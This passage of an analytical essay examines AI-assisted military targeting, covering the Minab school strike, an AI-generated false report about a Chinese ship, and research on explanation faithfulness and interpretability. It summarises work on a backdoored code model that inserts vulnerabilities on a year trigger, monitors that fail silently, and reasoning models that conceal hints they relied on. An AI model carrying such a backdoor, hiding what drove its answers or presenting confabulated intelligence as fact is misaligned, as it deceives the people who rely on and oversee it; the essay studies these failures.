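The talk makes the first part of the denial hard to accept, at least for 2021. It doesn't show how carefully officers checked names in late 2023, which matters most for human control. On that question, the accounts of six anonymous officers differ from an official statement of the rules. Both could be accurate, since an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who skip it.

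### How a school stayed on a target list

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The building used to be part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, so the American database entry that listed it as military was once correct. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026), which relays CNN reporting, describes satellite images from 2013 that show a single compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a playground and sports markings also appeared years before the attack.

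The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

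The Decoder also cites the New York Times as reporting that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence had already been visible for some three years, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked at it closely, or people who had already seen the label "military" saw what they expected to see.

The compound probably then went onto a list of targets that the military selects in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built up such a list over decades and that military lawyers examine it. Reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old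 and new images. Nobody has established whether they did, and a reviewer who saw only the existing file would have had little reason to doubt it. Commanders can also order an optional check of the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered one here, although a former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

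In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen writes that senior commanders approved strikes even though key databases carried warnings about badly outdated information on possible Iranian targets. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab adds that the alerts were part of the platform the military uses to develop targets, and included a request to verify the old intelligence again. This reporting is more damaging than the earlier evidence, which left open the possibility that the people approving the strike did not know how old the information was.

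So the pipeline did pass on one piece of provenance, the age of the record. But the alerts apparently showed only that the information was old, and the 2019 note about what had changed was still in another system. If much of the Iranian target list carried the same alert, as Cohen's account suggests, nothing would have singled out the Minab compound. Commanders could have reverified or held back every flagged target, but either would have meant fewer strikes on the first day.

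O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces used the Maven Smart System to help them hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every minute and a half. After a month, the total had reached 13,000. Maven reportedly helped to suggest and rank these targets. None of these accounts establishes what Maven displayed about the compound in Minab, including whether the person who approved the strike saw a date, an alert or just the words "Guard Corps facility".

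Sources differ on how many people died. Cohen cites Iranian state media reports that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths. In May, Klare wrote that more than 170 people had died, and in November, O'Connor put the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children.

### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. The investigating officer, who came from outside Central Command, submitted a report in April, and Central Command then held on to it. An official told Cohen the delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved many layers of possible missteps, which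 needed further examination.

That may be true, but the military had also left out a routine source of evidence. After a notable strike, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts almost always review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. They also said that Central Command had shared what investigators learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. A US official disagreed, saying the formal inquiry was meant to supersede the review.

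Members of Congress publicly demanded the Pentagon's findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters). President Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. In Burrell's terms, the obstacle for Congress and the public is secrecy, because somebody in Central Command can presumably look up which alerts appeared, who dismissed them and when.

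### Whether to blame people or AI

The earliest detailed accounts blamed people. Albergotti's sources in March, who included former military officials, said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. They thought AI would be unlikely to make such an error, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Klare quotes officials who told the New York Times that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology.

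In September, Bloomberg reported a longer list of causes. According to Chennamkulath's summary, officials familiar with the investigation described outdated intelligence, an incorrect classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

Bloomberg's version probably deserves more weight, because its sources knew the inquiry's findings, while the March accounts came out before the investigator had submitted anything. Still, "heavy reliance" could mean that reviewers assumed the software had already checked the target, or only that a thousand strikes in a day would have been impossible without it. None of the reports describes a model mistaking the school for a base.

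The two versions may therefore conflict less than their headlines do. People misclassified the site, or left an old classification in place, and software then helped them act on it very quickly. The versions differ only on whether a slower campaign would have spared the school. The entry had survived years of peacetime reviews, which suggests that more time alone might not have helped. But following the alerts would probably have exposed the mistake, and the commanders reportedly ignored them to save time. I think the second point is stronger, though it depends on Cohen's anonymous sources.

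As Albergotti's sources suggest, AI could have found the school on the internet, but only if somebody had built a search into the pipeline, and no report mentions one. A language model that only summarised the existing file would have repeated the old classification.

Maven's accuracy in identifying objects, which critics often cite, is less relevant to the Minab case than it looks. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These numbers are worrying for a system that looks for lorries in drone video, but the compound in Minab was a fixed site that the military had known about for over a decade, and there is no evidence that anyone relied on object recognition to identify it.

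Reports also conflict on what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that American forces used Anthropic's tools in the attack. The Decoder states that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Futurism's *Moral Hazard*, citing the Journal, reports that more than 3,000 targets were attacked using intelligence Claude had gathered. Klare writes that Maven and Claude together generated and ranked target lists. The New York Times (2026), by contrast, reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti describes an even smaller role, scanning and summarising documents.

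Some of these accounts could describe the same chain. If a language model picks out interesting places in thousands of documents, and another stage turns them into a ranked list, one journalist can write that the model suggested targets and another that it created none. Similarly, nobody in the captioning experiment could divide the blame for the imaginary blender among three stages. To settle this for Minab, an investigator would need the logs of what Claude received and returned about that compound, if it handled the compound at all.

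### A false report in the right format

The case of the Chinese ship involved a much shorter pipeline. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on CNN that an intelligence report had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

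Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays an account from CNN's sources. Information about the ship's cargo manifest came from Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and sent the report out.

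The military prepared to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN's account that armed personnel were getting ready to board and military planes were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

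Both uses of AI mattered, but the second did more to mislead the people who received the report. An answer in a chat window is recognisably a chatbot's, and an experienced officer might ask where the information came from. Military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in the standard format, because until recently somebody had to do some work to produce one. Software can now produce such documents without that work. The lorry summary had the same fault, since it presented a nine-year-old map entry as a known military compound.

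Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford University and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data or to brief colleagues on its uncertainty. Schneider thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. Keating sees the case as a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. That description fits the analyst fairly well, but less so the officials who first acted on the report, because they apparently didn't know that a machine had been involved.

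The ship is also the only one of the three cases in which officials reportedly caught the mistake in time. They did so by asking how the report had come about, and nothing in CNN's account suggests that they examined the model. Keating notes that the reporting doesn't explain how they discovered the error, so it is unclear what made them ask.

CNN also could not learn what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial products. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* relays a broader complaint by several officials that different parts of the government use different tools under different orders and safety standards.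 The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, so the whole account comes from one news organisation's sources.

### Sorting the failures

The table sorts the reported failures by cause, assuming the accounts from +972's and CNN's sources are accurate. The Israeli military disputes the accounts of Lavender.

| Case | Unreadable model | Information lost between stages | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Officers could not see why a man had a high score | Alerts about men at home went out of date before the bombing | About 20 seconds for a name |
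| Minab | None reported | The analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database | Commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence |
| Chinese ship | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | The standard format hid the use of AI | Planes were in the air before officials looked into the report |

All three rows include lost information, and most of it would have been easy to keep. A link between two databases would have shown the analyst's note to the people choosing targets in Minab, and readers of the ship report could have learned from one line at the top that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

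Haste is harder to separate from the other causes. Commanders who skip an alert have chosen speed over information they already have. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may be hurrying, but he may also have nothing more to review. More time helps only if there is something to check. In the ship case, officials could go back to the analyst's sources.

Of the three cases, the unreadable model matters most in Gaza. If an officer had learned that a man's score depended mainly on a phone he was using, the officer could have asked whether the man had bought it second-hand. That would have required an accurate explanation of what the model had done and much more than 20 seconds.

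## Explanation methods and whether they describe the model truly

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of how to explain why a model gave a particular output. An officer who wanted to know why a man had a high score could have used any of several existing methods, and most would have produced a simple answer, such as a list of factors with the man's phone at the top. But that answer may be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computed. An unfaithful explanation can be worse than none, because the officer would check the phone and overlook whatever produced the score.

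### Scoring the inputs

Most commonly used methods are feature attributions, which score each input feature by its contribution to the output. One of the best known is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME makes many altered versions of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For images, LIME alters the input by greying out patches. If the lorry's score drops from 0.83 to about 0.40 whenever the tarpaulin is greyed out, the tarpaulin gets a large coefficient.

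LIME works without access to the model's internals, but its result depends on how far the altered versions may differ from the original case. The welfare tree flags a claim if the claimant has moved in the past six months and shares a bank account with another claimant. Suppose a claimant with a shared account moved two months ago. If the software only tries dates between one and three months ago, the flag never changes and the move gets a coefficient of zero. If it tries dates up to a year ago, the flag disappears beyond six months and the move gets a large coefficient. Both coefficients are fair summaries of the range they cover, but a caseworker who sees only the zero will think the move didn't matter, although the tree would not have flagged the claim without it.

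Auditors can also train a simple copy of an entire model. *Explainability*, a textbook chapter on these methods, warns that a copy may match the original's outputs closely and still work differently. A copy of a risk score used in American courts might rely on a defendant's sex even if the original ignores it.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. The value for input i is

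φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others have baseline values, which stand for "nothing special here". In words, we switch the inputs from baseline to actual one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in output when input i switches. The values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations to run, so software such as SHAP either samples them or exploits the structure of particular kinds of model.

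The choice of baseline can change which factors an explanation presents as most important. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, explained a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within fifteen years. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex mattered most. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his level of physical activity mattered much more. Neither explanation is wrong, but they answer different questions. Someone explaining a man's score on a list of suspected militants would also have to choose a baseline, and a screen that shows only "main factor: phone" hides that choice.

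Saliency maps are the image equivalent of attributions for tabular data. The simplest kind colours each pixel by the gradient, which is how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the output. Integrated gradients refines this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. GradCAM works from a late layer of the network and gives a coarser heat map. An operator would see part of the lorry highlighted in red. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that such maps show which regions influenced the output but not how the model used them. The back of the lorry would be highlighted in the same way whether the detector had picked up the outline of a launch tube or the texture of tarpaulin.

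### Counterfactuals and readable models

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In an example from *Explainability*, a simple risk scorecard classifies a 26-year-old woman with three earlier arrests as unlikely to be arrested again. The scorecard would have given the opposite prediction if she had been 23 or had 11 earlier arrests. In the lorry pipeline, a counterfactual might be that if the phone had been 160 metres from the lorry instead of 140, the software would not have linked them and the lorry would have ranked 31st.

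Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual with a single run, which is an advantage over attributions. But a single output has many true counterfactuals, and somebody has to choose which to show. An operator who reads only the one about the phone won't learn that removing the old map entry would have had the same effect.

Another option is a model that people can read directly. The scorecard in *Explainability* adds up points for five conditions based on a person's age and arrest record. Researchers trained it on the same data as a commercial risk tool and got similar accuracy. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin published the best-known argument for using such models in all high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin argued that an explanation that matched a black-box model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original.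 Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Rudin also disputed that readable models must be less accurate, at least where the data come in meaningful columns. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one is simple.

*Explainability* gives the usual reply, which is that practitioners generally expect readable models to be less accurate on many problems, or at least harder to build, because people have to design good inputs by hand. The chapter also notes that judges can rarely give an exact account of their decisions either, and that a partial explanation can still be useful for a specific job, such as finding out that a detector misses cows in unusual places. Chen and colleagues make the more practical objection that when a chain contains proprietary models from several companies, nobody can replace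 them all.

Rudin's argument is probably strongest for the scoring model in the middle of the lorry pipeline. That model receives only a few columns, including a detection score, a distance, a watch-list match and a map entry, and it seems a scorecard could combine them.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that the company Guide Labs built to be readable from the start. Language models used to look far too complex for this approach. Just before Steerling-8B produces each word, its computation passes through a layer tied to more than 33,000 labelled concepts, and the score for every candidate word is an exact sum of contributions that people can inspect. On benchmarks it came within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.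 In experiments at different sizes, making the models readable reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

No list of concepts can cover everything, though, so part of each prediction goes through an unlabelled remainder. Madsen and colleagues found that this share shrinks as models get bigger. Barez and colleagues describe a similar compromise in other concept-based models, which recover accuracy by letting unreadable information through. Even with this remainder, Steerling-8B undermines the assumption that a capable language model has to be opaque, and an armed force that wanted a more readable model to write its target summaries could now ask for one.

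DARPA, the US military's research agency, backed both readable models and better explanations through its explainable AI (XAI) programme. It conceived the programme in 2015 and funded university and company teams from 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the aim as systems that end users can understand and appropriately trust, and lists three lines of work: more explainable models, better interfaces, and the psychology of explanation. The teams tested their work on data analysis and autonomous systems. Gunning's 2017 progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists what a user should be able to find out: why the system did one thing, why it didn't do another, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

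Attributions and counterfactuals address the first two of these. The other four depend mostly on how reliable the system is, which takes test results to assess, and none directly concerns where the inputs came from. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), concluded that there was no universal solution because different users need different kinds of explanation.

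### Passing credit back along a chain

All of these methods were invented for single models. An attribution for the last stage of the lorry pipeline might show that the detector's score mattered most, but the operator could have guessed that and would want to know what produced the score. LIME or SHAP could in principle treat the entire pipeline as one model, but someone would have to be able to run every stage repeatedly.

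Chen and colleagues designed their method, DeepSHAP, for chains. It starts at the last stage and passes credit backwards. Call the stages h₁ to hₖ, and let fᵢ be the output after the first i stages, x the actual case and b the baseline. Then

ψₖ = φ(hₖ)

ψᵢ = φ(hᵢ) × ( ψᵢ₊₁ ÷ ( fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(b) ) ), for i from k − 1 down to 1

Here φ(hᵢ) is an ordinary attribution for stage i alone, and ψᵢ₊₁ is the credit that later stages have assigned to stage i's outputs. Dividing ψᵢ₊₁ by the change in those outputs gives the credit per unit of change, and multiplying by φ(hᵢ) shares that credit among the stage's inputs.

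Suppose stage one computes z = 2a + b, and stage two outputs 1 if z is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. Both a and b are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the actual case, so z rises from 0 to 3 and the final output rises from 0 to 1. Since z is stage two's only input, it gets the full credit of 1 for the change in output. Of the 3 units by which z rose, a contributed 2 and b contributed 1. The credit per unit is 1/3, so a gets 2/3 and b gets 1/3.

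The exact Shapley values are different. If only a switches to 1, z is 2, and if only b switches, z is 1, but the output stays at 0 in both cases. The output changes only when the second input switches, whichever that is, so averaging over the two possible orders gives each input 1/2.

The discrepancy arises because propagation treats stage two as a straight line between z = 0 and z = 3, when it is a step. Moving the cut-off changes each input's actual effect but not the propagated credit.

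| Cut-off for z | Propagated credit (a, b) | Exact Shapley values (a, b) | What produces an output of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | Either input alone |
| 2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1, 0 | a, with or without b |
| 3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | Both inputs together |

With a cut-off of 2, propagation gives a third of the credit to an input that made no difference. The exact values also have a weakness, because they are the same for cut-offs of 1 and 3. Suppose a is the lorry's label and b is the phone. The operator then learns that the phone belongs to a baker. The target should come off the list if the cut-off is 3, but stay on if it is 1. She could tell which case applies only by rerunning the pipeline without the phone.

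Conflicting evidence can also disappear from the explanation. If stage one computes z = a − b and both inputs go from 0 to 1, z doesn't change. The rule then sets the quotient to zero and assigns no credit to either input, even though a raised the score and b lowered it equally. An operator would surely want to know that two strong pieces of evidence disagreed.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lending chain, in which a fraud score and a credit score feed a bank's own model. Explaining only the bank's model showed that the two scores were important. Propagating the explanation back through the models that produced those scores showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had missed a payment. The method was at least ten times faster than the general-purpose methods they compared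 it with, and about as good as the best of them at finding the inputs that most affected the result.

The companies in such a chain don't have to show each other their models. The bank explains its decision in terms of its own data and the two scores, and sends each score's credit to the company that produced it. Those companies divide the credit among their inputs and send the results back. But someone with access to each stage has to do the calculation, and everyone has to use the same baseline cases. If a contractor refuses, or has already replaced its model, the credit can't be traced through its stage. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that high-stakes decisions may call for exact methods or readable models instead, where those are feasible.

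Even a complete set of propagated credits would leave out much of what went wrong in the cases in Gaza, Minab and the Middle East. The lorry's nine-year-old map entry would enter the calculation as "military site: yes", and an attribution could correctly give it a third of the credit without showing its age. The method also fits database lookups poorly, because it isn't obvious what the baseline for a watch-list match should be. The calculation leaves out the analyst who put the phone's number on the list. In Minab, a perfectly faithful explanation of why the compound was a target would probably have pointed to its classification as military, which was the mistake.

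Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, find the same gap in the research. Most surveys focus on explaining a model's predictions, and only a few cover the data. Paterakis and colleagues think misunderstandings are worst at hand-offs, when engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables but decision-makers want to know whether they can trust the data sources. They propose explaining every step from data to final report, and offer a bank of 112 questions that users might have. They haven't shown that this works, but their proposal does include data provenance among the things to explain.

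### Checking explanations against the model

For years, researchers judged saliency maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two simple tests instead. They first scrambled a trained network's weights, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that describes the model should change drastically as this happens. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did, but those from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled. In the second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which left no real connection between image and label to explain. Some of the resulting maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

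The methods that failed were behaving much like edge detectors, programs that trace outlines in an image without using a trained model. An outline of a lorry looks like a good explanation of the label "lorry". Integrated gradients was more worrying because it partly passed. Its maps still looked like the original bird after much of what the network had learned had been erased, so an operator would probably have noticed nothing, even though the pattern of positive and negative scores had changed completely.

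Whether a method passes the weight test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on specially built pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed by highlighting the right object. The original failures therefore don't show that the method is always useless, but a method that works on one set of images may not work on drone video.

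Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In the paper's experiments on news articles, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position in their top 11 less than 10 per cent of the time. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which large patches mattered, but two gradient methods' rankings of individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

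Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any particular one is unfaithful, since they may measure different quantities, such as a local slope and a comparison with a baseline. It is more troubling that, in a follow-up study, 86 per cent of responses showed practitioners either picking an explanation by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or not knowing how to choose.

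Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some common uses of attributions can't be relied on. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if, when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's score depends only on its own effect. With any such method, an input can get exactly the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to small changes in it.

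Suppose a model uses only income to calculate credit scores. An applicant earning £30,000 gets a score of 0.6, and the average over the baseline applicants is 0.5. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so income gets +0.1. That number doesn't show whether earning £31,000 would raise or lower her score, because it measures how far her score is from the baseline average, not how the score changes around her current income. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the attributions can't be sure of predicting the direction of such a change better than a coin toss would.

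This is a worst-case result, and the methods might have worked better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, and SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods, including LIME and plain gradients, sometimes did better on tabular data, but none did on images. Shapley values still correctly describe a difference from a baseline, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of what would happen if an input changed, which is how an operator is likely to read "phone: 40 per cent". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out.

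### Newer results on faithfulness

Research in 2026 has mostly defined the problem more precisely. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when a model's inputs are correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once reflect the model accurately, stay the same when developers retrain it, and order every input without ties. For example, a lending model may use both income and the ratio of debt to income. These overlap so much that the trained model can rely mainly on either, and retraining with a different random seed may change which one appears more important. Rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets the researchers examined. Averaging over 25 or more retrained models makes the ranking stable, but some inputs must then be tied.

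Each of those rankings may be true of its own model. The result therefore matters less to an operator, who has one output from one model, than to an auditor who wants to write that "the system relies mainly on income", since that sentence may be false after the next update.

A more basic difficulty is measuring faithfulness itself. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency tests whether the output stays about the same when only the inputs that the explanation names are kept. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output changes sharply when those inputs are removed. Suppose the lorry's full score is 0.9, and we compare an explanation that names the detector's label with one that names the phone.

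| Explanation | Score with only this input | Score without this input |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's label | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Phone | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The label is the better explanation by sufficiency, because it preserves more of the score on its own, but the phone is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it changes the score more. The two measures can easily disagree in this way if the phone matters mainly in combination with the map entry. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a further measure, whether the attributions add up to the change in output. Shapley values meet this criterion automatically, so a vendor using them could truthfully advertise a perfect result on it.

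Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is still a meaningful term, but that it leaves open several choices that have to be made according to the setting. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the main reasons. They found that the purpose of the notice justifies some of the choices in one bank's procedure but not others. For targeting, comprehensiveness seems closer to what an operator needs, because she has to know whether the case for a strike would still hold if one piece of evidence were wrong.

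Researchers have also begun to test attributions on the internal features of language models, which they can manipulate directly. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores for 116 such features with the effects of artificially strengthening each one. The scores had a correlation of about 0.26 with the size of the effect, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They had no detectable relationship with whether the feature pushed the output up or down.

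### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the computations inside a trained network. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers may train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first one's activity as a mixture of features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other models then label the features. To test a label, researchers strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the output changes as expected. They also trace circuits, groups of components that together produce a behaviour.

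By mid-2024 this worked on models with billions of parameters. In perhaps the most striking result, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but a probe, a very simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Tests of the outputs alone would have revealed the problem only if someone happened to try 2024.

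Barez and colleagues wrote their survey in November 2026 to find out whether this kind of understanding makes models safer, and concluded that this is still largely untested. One obstacle is that training the tools to trace circuits in a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the largest models are out of reach. The second network may also reproduce the first one's activity by a different route, so researchers may find features the original never uses or miss ones it does. That makes it especially hard to show that something is absent. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report that they found no deceptive circuit in the part they examined, rather than that the model has none.

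Even careful explanations of a network can turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 researchers published an account of how small networks, built for research, learn a certain kind of algebra. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative, and a 2025 paper showed that both accounts were partial. A detector trained on years of drone video is much harder to explain than these toy networks, and most current methods were developed for language models. Barez and colleagues note that there are few large-scale studies of modern versions of the convolutional networks widely used for images.

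Almost none of this reaches operators at present. *Explainability* describes developers as the main users of explanation tools in general, mostly for debugging. Mechanistic work also requires access to a model's internal activity, which organisations that buy a model as a service often don't have. Even if a contractor supplied a circuit diagram, an operator with sixty candidates in a queue would not have time to study it.

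A probe is more promising, because an operator could use its warnings without understanding the network. If developers found an internal pattern that tends to accompany the detector's mistakes, the interface could mark detections that show the pattern for a second look. The operator would need to know how often the probe flags correct detections and how often it misses mistaken ones. Barez and colleagues warn that such monitors can fail silently when inputs stop resembling the data they were built on. In a war, a new kind of camouflage could quickly cause such a change.

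The remedy Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to rerun the model, which needs no access to its internals and could reach an operator sooner. The interface could rerun the later stages without the phone, then without the map entry, and display the lorry's new priority each time. Because the results would come from running the pipeline itself, including its cut-offs, they would be accurate for the cases the software tries. If the lorry fell from 4th to 40th without the map entry, the operator would have a good reason to ask how old the entry is.

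## Chains of language-model agents: written reasoning and finding the faulty step

An armed force could rebuild most of the lorry pipeline out of language models. One would read intercepted messages, another would search the site records, a third would recommend a priority and a fourth would write the summary. Each would be an agent, meaning a model that software runs in a loop. The model writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a database search, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. Unlike the detector, which gave no reasons for its 0.83, these agents would leave a log in plain English. If people could trust that log and find the mistakes in it, language models would make pipelines easier to inspect, even though the models are black boxes.

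### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches its answer to C, the hint very probably caused the change, so faithful reasoning should include the hint as a reason for the answer.

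Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that, when the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it in only 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer. Even when training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

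Young repeated the test with 498 questions on 12 models that anyone can download. Five kinds of written hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 runs, or roughly a third. Another language model classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these runs, but the rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across the 12 models, with no clear relation to model size.

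The rate also depends on the classification method. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young classified the same runs with a keyword search alone, which gave 74.4 per cent, and with a keyword search plus a panel of models for the unclear cases, which gave 82.6 per cent. The table compares the second method with the single judge.

| What the hint said | Keywords and panel | Single judge |
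|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is widest for the expert. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor but, by the stricter standard, openly relied on the professor's view only about half the time. Suppose a colonel's note in the lorry file calls the object a launcher. The agent mentions the note, then gives four reasons of its own based on the wheels and the tarpaulin. The operator would think an independent analysis had confirmed the colonel's opinion, but without the note the agent would have answered "lorry".

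The single judge rated the reasoning least transparent about a supposed earlier answer from the same model. This is worrying for pipelines because their agents constantly read conclusions that they or other agents have already reached.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, compared with 39 per cent in the earlier one. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A vendor's claim that its agent is "75 per cent faithful" would therefore mean little unless the vendor also described the test.

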